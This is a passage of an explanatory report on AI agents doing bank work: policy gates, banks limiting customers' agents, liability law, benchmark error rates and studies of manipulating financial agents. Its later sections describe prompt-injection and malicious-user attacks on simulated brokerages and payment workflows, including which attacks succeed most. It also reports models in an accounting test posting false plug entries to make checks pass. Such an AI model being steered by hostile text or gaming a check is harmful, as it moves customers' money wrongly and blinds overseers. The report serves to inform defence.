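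The bank could add a rule that compares declared savings with total pay. That would catch this owner, but it would also stop an honest applicant who had invested well. A launderer could still get past it by claiming an inheritance, or any other source of money the bank hadn't anticipated when it wrote its rules.

The gate can also go wrong if its facts come from the agent, which might record a blank page as the ownership document. Sprung proposes validating whatever a model extracts and recording its origin and limitations. That helps, but checking that a scanned page proves ownership is much harder than comparing $480 with $48.

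### What rules can decide

Rules work well when the firm can state a condition in advance and check it against a record that the agent didn't write. This covers most questions about amounts, duplicates, permissions, deadlines and missing documents. For example, a gate can stop a SAR narrative that mentions a payment that isn't in the bank's records, and it can warn staff when the 30-day deadline is near. Rules can't establish whether an explanation is believable. An investigator or a model has to judge whether eight cash deposits are suspicious, and the gate can only control whose judgment the bank acts on.

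The third view is therefore strongest for refunds, transfers and routine ledger entries, where the first view is expensive. For KYC and AML decisions, it must be combined with one of the others. For instance, the gate could block any account opening that lacks an analyst's recorded approval, which would enforce the first view in software.

Fixed rules can also be wrong, and a faulty rule repeats its error in every case it applies to. The Post Office's faulty Horizon system was conventional software, and so was the monitoring software at TD Bank that excluded whole types of payment. American regulators' revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, doesn't count rule-based processes like these as models. Sprung points out that the regulators did not declare them safe by excluding them. Banks still have to govern them through their usual software controls, including tests and approval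 of changes.

There is less evidence on how much useful work a gate prevents. Sprung reports that a working implementation meets the paper's requirements, but reports no comparison with other designs. Mao and colleagues end their survey by proposing benchmarks. A good test for banks would be to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a gate, then count the harmful and correct actions that the gate stopped.

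The cost of a gate depends on how many errors it stops and how many correct actions it stops. Suppose a gate stops 80% of the refund agent's errors and 1% of its correct refunds. Out of 600 refunds an hour, it would stop about five wrong ones and six correct ones. It would save $192 of the firm's $240 hourly loss, and if a person spends three minutes reviewing each stopped request, the review would cost about $27 an hour. If the gate stopped 10% of the correct refunds instead, the review would cost about $160 an hour, and 59 shoppers an hour would be waiting for money the firm owed them. The firm would still save slightly more than it spent on review, but it might lose customers because of the delays.

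### American banks restrict their customers' agents

In October 2026 several large American banks applied a crude version of this view to their customers' personal AI agents. Some customers had given these agents their banking passwords so that the agents could manage their money. The launch of Muse, a personal assistant from Meta, a few weeks earlier seems to have been the immediate trigger for the banks' response, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

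A bank can't test or correct an agent that another company runs, but it can control what the agent's connection allows. The bank has almost no control when a customer gives the agent their password. According to the National Law Review, the bank's systems can't distinguish the agent from the customer, so the agent has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. Even an agent that was only asked to summarise last month's spending could empty the account.

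The banks' responses differed, as the National Law Review and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* report:

| Firm | Restriction | What it still allowed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not log in with customers' credentials | Read-only access to data such as balances, through approved providers |
| Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through certain approved providers |
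| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | A connection for reading information, with no power to move money |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits | Working with AI companies so that a person authorises money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | No general block, but it may restrict particular tools | Customers may use agents at their own risk |

Schwab's plan is the closest to a policy gate. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that outside agents could retrieve balances and do research through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Schwab itself would make the connection read-only by refusing permission for transactions, because the protocol doesn't do so. A request to move money would therefore fail even if a fraudster had tricked the customer's agent into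 making it.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise money leaving an account. His approach combines two of the three views, since software would control what the agent can reach and a person would decide on each payment. It would remove much of the benefit for a customer who wanted an agent to pay the bills without being asked.

The banks were responding mainly to a risk. News reports described agents that seemed to exceed their users' instructions, and some that phoned bank call centres, but IBTimes UK notes that the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Morgan Stanley, which also blocked outside agents, said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab was blocking only about 10 to 20 attempts a week.

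Besides their security concerns, banks have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. The National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that agents could automatically shift savings from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A ban on transfers therefore protects the banks' cheap deposits as well as their customers.

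The technology investor David Sacks argued that most of the reported activity was customers sharing their credentials, not cyberattacks. In comments quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he called read-only access a sensible interim step and said banks should move towards supporting their customers' agents. His example was American Express, which has an authorised connection in Muse that lets users grant, limit and revoke access. AI companies have also moved towards narrower access. Google and Anthropic have introduced read-only tools for reviewing personal finances, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

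A bank could allow more than read-only access and still keep control if each agent had its own credential and limits. A customer could then let an agent pay only the electricity company, up to $150 a month. The National Law Review suggests that banks consider this kind of access. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that includes agent identities, spending limits and a way to revoke access, though few systems use it yet. For American bank accounts, much depends on a federal open banking rule that is still under revision. It will affect who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

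### Who pays for a customer's agent's mistake

Banks also rewrote their terms while restricting access. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from a customer's AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Under JPMorgan's new agreement, which the National Law Review dates to 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Citi changed its terms in November, and Citizens and PNC took a similar position. According to TechRadar, Citi holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

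Contracts can't settle this alone, because federal law, mainly Regulation E, limits how much of the loss from an unauthorised transfer a bank can put on a consumer. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave another person the means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority given, as a family member might.

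If an agent counts as such a person, the banks' terms mostly repeat existing law. A customer who shares a password with an agent and asks it to pay a $200 bill would bear the loss if the agent sent $2,000 to the wrong company. But the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person with access, or treat the agent as a tool and its transfers as the customer's own. The customer would probably bear the loss either way.

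The terms are much harder to enforce when a criminal steals the password. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a consumer shares account details with another company and a fraudster hacks that company and uses the details to send money out of the account. The bureau also says that an agreement can't waive the consumer's rights under the law, and that a consumer's negligence can't increase their liability. If Citi relied on its terms to refuse a customer in this position, it would appear to be breaking the law as the bureau interprets it.

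The difference to the customer can be large. As Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains, a customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. A customer who reports later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer, loses at most $500. After that there is no cap on further losses that an earlier report would have prevented. Applied to a $2,000 transfer, the rules seem to work out as follows:

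| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The customer's agent misread an instruction | The customer, in full |
| A hacker stole the password from the agent's provider and sent the money | The bank, except for up to $50 or $500 if the customer reports in time |
| The bank's own agent sent the wrong amount | The bank, which must correct the error |
| Hidden text on a web page led the customer's agent to pay a criminal | Unclear |

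In the last case, the bank could argue that the customer gave the agent access and the agent exceeded its authority. The customer could reply that a criminal caused the transfer by fraud. The bureau treats a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks someone into handing over a password and then uses it, but here the criminal never had the password. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

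Withdrawing an agent's access may also cause disputes. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the new terms, Wells Fargo requires customers to revoke the agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did and show it on request. The bank explains that customers can revoke permission outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. But under Regulation E, the customer's liability depends on whether they have notified the bank. If a customer had given notice, refusing to cover a later transfer because they had no proof from the agent's provider would be hard to reconcile with the regulation. If each agent had a separate credential, the bank could revoke the access itself and record when it did.

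Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the furniture importer gave an outside agent the password to its business account, these limits would not apply, and the importer's position would depend on its contract with the bank and on other law.

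## How often agents get financial tasks wrong

The size of the loss from an agent's mistakes depends on how many it makes, no matter who bears the loss. The examples so far used invented error rates of 1% for refunds and 2% for KYC decisions. A lot depends on these rates, including the amount above which a firm should have a person review a refund.

People who favor giving agents more freedom assume that errors are rare and that a firm can detect the ones that occur, so it can let the agent work alone and fix the occasional mistake. Opponents assume that many errors go undetected, or that an agent's answers vary so much between runs that a good test result does little to predict how it will handle the next customer. Each side can be right about different tasks at the same bank.

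### Reading, judging and acting

An agent can misread a document, draw the wrong conclusion from facts it has read correctly, or carry out a sound decision badly. These errors come to light in different ways:

| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The agent records the furniture importer's expected monthly receipts as $300,000 instead of $30,000 | Comparing the file with the application form |
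| Judgment | The agent lists all eight cash deposits correctly and puts them down to seasonal trade | A second investigation, or a police inquiry years later |
| Execution | The agent rightly decides to refund $40 and pays it twice | Comparing the ledger with the bank statement |

Agents seem to do best at extracting information. The Paypers reports "up to 99%" accuracy on this task in Incore Bank's trial. McKinsey found agents weaker at judgment, which CafeF reports includes assessing whether information about a customer's wealth is consistent.

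This is a problem for the optimistic case, because errors of judgment are also the hardest to detect. A clerk can find the extra zero in the importer's file in a minute, but someone has to redo the investigation to find out that the deposits weren't seasonal.

### Running the same case twice

A language model may give different answers to the same question, because the software that runs it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Run-to-run consistency is the share of repeated runs on the same input in which an agent gives its most common answer. If an agent rates the importer's risk ten times from the same file, and the results are "medium" eight times and "high" twice, its consistency on that file is 80%.

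According to The Tribune, McKinsey's October 2026 report on financial crime describes a bank that ran ten evaluations across its customer onboarding process, measuring accuracy, consistency, processing time and cost. The bank set minimums of 80% for accuracy and 70% for consistency. Consistency ranged from 72% to 100% across the "published evaluations", and in the weakest one about one run in four gave a different answer. The Tribune doesn't name the bank or say that the published evaluations are the bank's own ten, though the context suggests they are. If so, the range describes only that bank's onboarding work.

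Both minimums are low for decisions that take effect without review. At 80% accuracy, the hypothetical KYC agent would get 40 of its 200 daily decisions wrong, instead of four. The bank may have meant its minimums for drafts that staff correct, where they would be easier to defend.

When a task has only one right answer, inconsistent answers prove that an agent makes errors. If it rates the same customer's risk "medium" in 72 runs out of 100 and "high" in the other 28, at least 28 runs are wrong. Consistent answers don't prove that an agent is right, because one that answers "medium" in all 100 runs may be applying the bank's risk policy incorrectly every time.

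McKinsey notes that banks often lack good measures of how agents reason and behave, although such evaluations are fairly cheap because they don't need labelled data (cases whose right answer is already known). A consistency test is one such evaluation, but because it doesn't check answers against known right ones, it can't detect a mistake that the agent always makes.

Repeated mistakes also can't be caught by running the agent twice and sending any disagreement to a person. If an agent gets a yes-or-no decision wrong 10% of the time and its errors are random, both runs will be wrong in 1% of cases and the two will disagree in 18%. Reviewing that 18% would cut the bank's error rate from 10% to 1%, provided the reviewers get those cases right. But if the agent makes the same mistakes on every run, the two runs never disagree and the error rate stays at 10%.

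### How small errors add up

Errors compound over the steps of a task as they do over the fields of a KYC file. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and we again assume that errors are independent, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of getting all 20 steps right. About 18 of every 100 applications like the importer's would contain at least one error.

| Each step right | All 10 steps right | All 20 steps right | All 33 steps right |
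|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

To complete 20 steps correctly 99% of the time, an agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

This calculation is too pessimistic if something catches mistakes before the final step. Suppose ordinary software checks each step and stops four in five errors, which the agent then corrects. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a clean result after 20 steps rises from 82% to 96%. A policy gate that checks every tool call can therefore be more effective than a single review at the end, but only for errors that fixed rules can detect.

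The calculation also treats all errors as equal. A misspelt street name on the importer's form probably affects nothing else, but an agent that misreads the expected receipts early on will use the wrong figure in every later comparison.

### Refunds and account changes

Sierra, an American company that sells customer-service agents, maintains a family of tests called τ-bench (tau-bench). Each test puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer and gives it tools that change a database. The original release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, and a telecoms version followed in 2025. The scoring program compares the final database with the correct result, so an agent fails if it tells the customer it has sent a $40 refund but never calls the refund tool.

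The tests also measure reliability with a score called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. The pass^1 score is the ordinary success rate, while pass^4 counts only tasks that the agent gets right in all four attempts. The pass^4 score matters to a bank because many of its customers will have the same problem.

In March 2026, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced τ-Banking, a set of 97 banking tasks at a fictional financial technology firm. During the conversation, the agent has to search 698 documents on the firm's products and internal procedures. Some tools appear only in these documents, so the agent can't use them unless it finds the right page. On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, with a maximum of 33 calls.

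In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The firm's rules for that card and the customer's recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that freezes it fails the task.

The best model in March, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed only about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt. Scores have risen quickly since:

| Results from | Leading model | Right on one attempt | Right on all four |
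|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | No figure |

The second row and the 9.3% in the first row come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. With a different document search method, GPT-5.2 got 13.4% of the tasks right on all four attempts, so reliability improved less than the table shows. The third row comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, in which Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored within a point of the leader.

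Part of the rise may come from fixes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a version with updated tasks and a grader that no longer marked some correct attempts as wrong. Some of the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, may not have taken the test at all, so current models may be able to score higher than 51.3%.

### What the failures have in common

Difficulty finding the right document explains only some of the failures. When Shi and colleagues gave the models every document a task required, the best model's success rate rose to only 39.7%. When they put the whole library into the models' instructions, the best rate was about 12%, lower than when the models searched for documents themselves.

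Repeated attempts show that GPT-5.2 failed some tasks consistently and others only some of the time. With the search method that gave it 13.4% on all four attempts, it scored 24.7% on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed all four on only about 0.4% of tasks (0.247⁴). It passed all four on 13 of the 97 tasks, so it must have handled some reliably and failed others nearly every time. But almost half of its successes came on tasks that it also failed at least once. A bank that tested it once per task and approved it for the tasks it passed would have approved it for many that it couldn't do reliably.

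Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failed attempts by cause, so their percentages are rough. In about 23% of failures, the agent searched badly or made an assumption when it should have asked. One customer wanted to know which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. In about 14.5%, the agent misjudged how products interact, for example by choosing a savings account with a promotional bonus over one that paid more without one.

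Two less common causes matter more for money movement. In about 5% of failures, the agent took steps in the wrong order. The firm automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that files the customer's dispute before requesting the increase is refused. In about 4%, the agent believed the customer over the firm's records. After agents filed a dispute, the system's response listed it as under review, but many paid out the credits when the customer claimed that all the disputes had been approved. A policy gate that checked the dispute's status would have blocked all of those payments.

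Sierra describes another problem, in which an agent does what the customer asked and then takes an extra action that seems helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer asked only for a replacement card. The extra action may be valid in form and within the agent's permissions, so a gate might let it through.

### From test scores to error rates

These scores don't mean a bank's agent would get half its cases wrong. Sierra designed τ-Banking to be hard, and says leading models routinely exceed 80% on the retail, airline and telecoms tests, where the rules are simpler. A single mistake also fails the whole task, and the scores don't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. An agent that gives up and passes the customer to a person may be marked as failing, just like one that credits the wrong account. That difference matters a great deal when deciding how much autonomy to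 give an agent.

Even so, 80% is well below the 99% in the refund example. If one refund in five went wrong and the other assumptions stayed the same, reviewing a refund would pay for itself above about $4, instead of $83. Nearly every refund would then go to a person, as in the first view. A firm with a simple returns policy may have a far lower error rate, but it would have to measure that rate on its own refunds before relying on it.

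Another limitation is that the simulated customers are more predictable than real ones, who may be confused, angry or vague. The simulated customers do seem to follow their instructions, though. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error serious enough to spoil the task.

Newer models still get the same task right on one attempt and wrong on another. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* gives agents five attempts at each of 80 tasks, which involve answering numerical questions from spreadsheets and documents. The tasks are analysts' work and don't involve moving money. In December 2026, Inkling 2 Mini solved 91.3% of the tasks at least once. It was not in the top three, and no model outside the top three solved more than 61.3% of the tasks on all five attempts. Inkling 2 Mini must therefore have been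 right on some attempts and wrong on others in at least 24 tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that stricter measure, at 62.5%, although it wasn't among the top three on a single attempt. A bank that chose a model by its single-attempt score could easily end up with a less reliable one.

### Closing a company's books

A ledger agent builds on its own earlier entries, because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. In summer 2025, the accounting software company Penrose tested how this affects errors. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, required models to close the books of a real software company using a year of its financial data. Closing the books means making the internal records agree with bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers, according to the accounting firm GMA CPA.

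In Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were within about 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Over the following months, all the models accumulated errors, and balances ended up more than 15% out, or about half a million dollars. Twelve monthly errors of 1% in the same direction would add up to only 12%, so the later months must have gone worse than the first. A trial that stopped after one month would therefore have been very misleading.

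Penrose also found that some models cheated when the totals failed to match, bringing in unrelated transactions to make the check pass. An accountant would call this a plug, and auditors look for it because it hides the discrepancy. The check had correctly shown that something was wrong, but the models could post entries and had been told to make the numbers agree, and posting a false entry was easier than finding the real mistake. A firm can reduce this risk by letting the agent report a mismatch and stop, and by having a person or separate software examine any entry the agent posts after a failed check.

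The models in that test are now more than a year out of date, and newer ones do better on single entries. In a 2026 test by DualEntry, an accounting software vendor, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.2% overall, according to ERP News. It scored above 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, and lower on multi-step tasks.

Long tasks remain difficult in other tests too. *FinBalance* (2026) gave six models sets of invented invoices, statements and other source documents, and had them produce the journal entries and a balance sheet. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. When the researchers had ordinary ledger software add up each model's entries, the software sometimes produced a correct balance sheet from entries the model had added up wrongly. A bank can easily avoid these errors by having ledger software do the addition.

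Errors in the entries themselves are harder to remove. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tests both leading and weaker models on accounting for crypto-assets. Models posted to a wrong account in 2,328 of 4,248 runs (55%), but got an amount wrong in only 198 (under 5%). In 2,141 of the runs with a wrong account, the entry had the right number of lines, so the model had usually replaced one account with another rather than omitted a line.

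That is about the worst pattern for automatic checks, because an entry with the right amount in the wrong account can still balance and match the invoice amount, like the card-terminal repair that an agent booked as new equipment. A cap on the size of entries wouldn't stop it, and a comparison with the bank statement would catch it only if the wrong account happened to be cash. Crypto accounting is unusual and its rules are fairly new, so error rates for ordinary bookkeeping should be lower. But if the pattern holds there, a person reviewing an agent's entries should spend less time on the amounts, which software can check, and more on which accounts the agent chose.

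### The agent that gave away 52 million tokens

The best-known case of an agent sending the wrong amount took place outside banking. In February 2026, a developer was running an experimental agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. A stranger on X asked it for a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, supposedly to pay for a relative's medical treatment. The agent tried to send about 52,000 of its LOBSTAR tokens but sent about 52 million.

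The developer reportedly traced the error to a restart that left the agent without a correct count of its tokens, while others suspected a misplaced decimal point. Either way, it was an execution error, because even if the stranger's story was false, the stranger had not asked for 52 million tokens.

News reports valued the gift at anywhere from $250,000 to more than $440,000. These figures are the number of tokens times the market price, which assumes that all of them could have been sold at that price. Few people were trading LOBSTAR, and each sale pushed the price down, so the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000. That is still more than a hundred times what the agent had meant to give. No one could reverse the transfer, because a blockchain has no bank that can recall a payment.

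A bank would normally have several chances to stop such a transfer. A policy gate with a $500 limit on gifts would have blocked it, as would a rule comparing the amount with what the stranger had asked for. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often a bank's agent would make this mistake, but it shows that an agent can choose a sensible action and still get the amount wrong by a factor of a thousand. The Citigroup employee made the same kind of error in 2024, by a much larger factor.

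### Why banks' own error rates are hard to find

Public reports of mistakes by banks' own agents are scarce, for at least three possible reasons. Few firms give their agents broad autonomy, so staff may correct most mistakes before they take effect. Banks have little reason to publish the rest, and they often aren't allowed to disclose mistakes involving a suspicious activity report. Some errors, such as a wrongly closed alert, may not have been noticed yet. The lack of reports therefore doesn't show whether the error rate is very low or high.

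The results banks do report are mostly favourable. According to CafeF, McKinsey says productivity has roughly doubled in the projects it took part in, with quality equal to or better than before. The Tribune reports that McKinsey also expects agents to improve consistency because they structure reports uniformly. But two reports with identical headings can still reach different conclusions about the same customer.

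Hardly any of this evidence includes an error rate for people doing the same work. AccountingBench used the accountant's figures as the correct answers, so it could not measure the accountant's own errors. If analysts wrongly close 5% of alerts, an agent that wrongly closes 3% is an improvement, even though 3% sounds alarming.

A bank could settle much of the disagreement for itself by applying the blind rechecks suggested earlier for investigations to a random sample of every kind of decision, including those people made without an agent. It would record each error's type and cost, and whether an existing control had already caught it. It would also run some of the agent's cases several times to separate random errors from repeated ones.

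The bank needs a large sample to show that errors are rare. As a rule of thumb, if staff recheck n cases and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs 300 error-free cases, and for 0.1% it needs 3,000. The refund agent handles 3,000 refunds in five hours. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours and cost $1,250, which most payment firms could afford every month. At ten KYC rechecks a day, reaching 3,000 would take 300 working days. By then the bank would probably have moved to a newer model and would have to start again.

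The bank also needs to know how much human review helps. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests collecting evidence on where a person's intervention catches a material problem, changes the proposed action, or only adds delay. If a bank collected this evidence separately for refunds, ledger entries, alerts and KYC decisions, it could work out which of its agent's actions a person still needs to approve.

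## How easily agents are manipulated into harmful actions

A bank can recheck past decisions to measure how often its agent makes ordinary mistakes, but this is a poor guide to how the agent will behave when somebody is trying to deceive it. In finance, much of what an agent reads comes from people who may profit from its errors. A company applying for an account supplies its own KYC documents, a supplier writes its own invoices, and a shopper who wants a refund writes the complaint. Anyone who sends money can usually add a payment reference, which is free text shown next to the transfer.

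An agent's ordinary errors fall in both directions, at a fairly steady rate until the firm changes the model or the work. Errors caused by deception favour the deceiver, who can repeat whatever worked and tell other people about it. Suppose the refund agent gets six of its 600 refunds an hour wrong without being deceived. If 5% of the requests start coming from people who know a trick that works half the time, the agent will pay about 15 more wrong refunds an hour, an increase the firm could not have predicted from its earlier measurements.

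### Dishonest users and hostile documents

A dishonest user may try to manipulate an agent directly, as when a shopper tries to talk the refund agent into paying money that isn't owed. An agent can also encounter hostile text while working for an honest user. For example, an analyst may ask a KYC agent to check the furniture importer's papers, and those papers may contain such text.

Least privilege works well against dishonest users. If a shopper's chat can only request refunds on that shopper's own orders, even a completely deceived agent can do little damage. The analyst's agent needs broader access because it reads whole files and drafts decisions. Someone with no access of their own can exploit all of the agent's access through a hostile document.

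Three kinds of harm are possible in the work described so far:

- **A false clearance:** text in the importer's papers leads the agent to record an ownership check as complete, and the analyst sees a clean file.
- **A misdirected refund:** a shopper persuades the agent to pay a refund that isn't owed, or a stranger's message leads it to send an honest shopper's refund to the wrong card.
- **An omission from a SAR draft:** text in an invoice or payment reference leads the agent to leave two of the eight cash deposits out of its timeline, which makes the case look weaker.

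The omission is probably the hardest to notice, because every sentence in the draft may be true.

### Attacks on a simulated brokerage

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents in simulated copies of services such as PayPal, Gmail and the share-trading app Robinhood. The finance part has 600 tasks. In 200, the agent does ordinary work such as placing trades and processing payments. In another 200, the user is malicious, and in the last 200, the user is honest but the agent encounters hostile material. An attack counts as successful only if the harmful action shows up in the simulated accounts and messages, so merely agreeing to make a payment isn't enough.

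The results depend on the model and on the framework, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls:

| Model and framework | Ordinary tasks completed | Malicious users' attacks that succeeded | Hostile-material attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 97.1% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 92.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 94.9% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
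| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 96.5% | 11.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 92.8% | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 12.8% | 37.8% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 18.5% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.6% | 30.5% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 97.7% | 51.5% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 92.4% | 68.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 95.1% | 22.0% | 60.0% |

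A bank that compared these agents only on ordinary work would see hardly any difference between most of them. An agent that does ordinary work poorly can still be manipulated into harmful actions. GPT-OSS-120B completed about one ordinary task in eight but carried out a third of the attacks, because a single harmful trade takes fewer steps than a portfolio review.

These rates don't measure how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed, because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked on another model, GPT-5.1. When they stated the malicious goals without disguise, eight of the nine combinations refused every time, and Gemini 3 Pro complied 2.5% of the time. The low rates for Claude may also understate its vulnerability, because an attacker who prepared specifically for Claude might do better. The tasks cover trading and payments, not KYC or SARs, and newer models such as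 GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the tests.

The success rate also depended on where the hostile text was. With OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own framework, attacks succeeded only 1–4% of the time when the text was in the pages and messages the agent read, but 47–55% of the time when it was in the descriptions of the agent's tools. The importer can put text in its papers but can't normally change the bank's tools, so the lower range is closer to what a KYC agent faces from a customer. The higher range is more relevant to a bank that connects its agent to tools from outside suppliers.

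Attacks worked best when the harmful action resembled what the user had asked for. Averaged over nine combinations, attacks that inflated the size of a requested trade succeeded 40.7% of the time, and attacks that switched a purchase to a sale, or the reverse, succeeded 38.5%. Redirecting a legitimate payment worked in about 24% of attempts, but selling the whole portfolio and sending the money away worked in only 3.2%. By analogy, a manipulated refund agent is more likely to change the amount or the card than to make a large transfer that nobody requested. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every detail of a tool call with the user's original instruction.

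### Refusals that come too late

An agent can carry out part of a malicious request before refusing it. In OpenAI's framework, GPT-5.2 resisted 97 of the 200 malicious users' attacks by the researchers' count. In about a quarter of those 97, it had already made harmful tool calls, with an average of 3.6 per case. In one case it placed six trades before it stopped and gave a safety warning.

Counting these cases changes the comparison between models:

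| Model | Attack fully succeeded | At least one harmful tool call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | About 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | About 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | About 9% |

The right-hand column adds the late refusals to the full successes. GPT-5.4 looks much safer than GPT-5.2 on full successes alone, but most of that advantage disappears in the combined count.

A bank should therefore count harmful actions instead of refusals. If refunds stay pending for an hour, the bank could also cancel everything an agent has requested in a conversation as soon as the agent refuses to continue.

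### What happens when the attacker tries again

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 31 simulated financial workflows, including due diligence on companies, KYC at a crypto exchange and the review of cross-border transfers. The agents could change the databases, and the test software checked whether they had done something forbidden, such as approving a loan above the limit. The researchers defined 107 weaknesses and attacked each one in eight ways, for 856 attacks in total. They also included 107 honest requests to measure false alarms.

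The table shows six of the ten models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one attack exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini Flash (preview) | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

A fraudster needs only one attack to work, so the right-hand column is the better guide for a bank. The two Claude models rank in the opposite order there, because Haiku resisted slightly more attacks overall but its failures were spread over more weaknesses.

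Clear limits seem to help agents resist manipulation. One agent refused a loan of 1.5 million yuan to an applicant who earned 15,000 a month because its instructions capped loans at 15 times monthly income. In the transfer review, by contrast, an attack succeeded every time in getting the agent to split a large transfer into smaller ones, which can avoid automatic reporting.

Some of these weaknesses come from the tools, not the model. The payment tool in the transfer review had a setting that let the agent override a match on a sanctions list. A bank could remove that setting so that even a manipulated agent couldn't use it. FinVault counts every successful attack equally, whether it leaks one record or sends money to a sanctioned company.

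Repeated attempts to manipulate an agent can succeed even when each one has little chance. PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say* describes Freysa, a public game from 2024 whose developers told an AI agent never to release the cryptocurrency it held. Players paid a fee for each attempt to persuade it to release the money. After 482 attempts, one player got about $47,000.

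One success in 482 attempts is a rate of 0.2%. A bank that tested such an agent with 100 attacks would have about an 81% chance of seeing none succeed, assuming the attempts were independent and equally good. A security executive told PYMNTS that AI systems used in finance have safeguards that would have blocked the winning attempt. That may be true, and Freysa is weak evidence about today's models, but a small test can still miss a weakness that attacks rarely exploit.

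### Pressure over several turns

A customer can also keep pressing an agent within one conversation. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced CNFinBench, which includes 321 four-turn conversations. A second language model plays the attacker and adapts each message to the previous reply. It is set up to get the tested model to help with financial crime, abuse its access to systems, or give distorted financial judgments.

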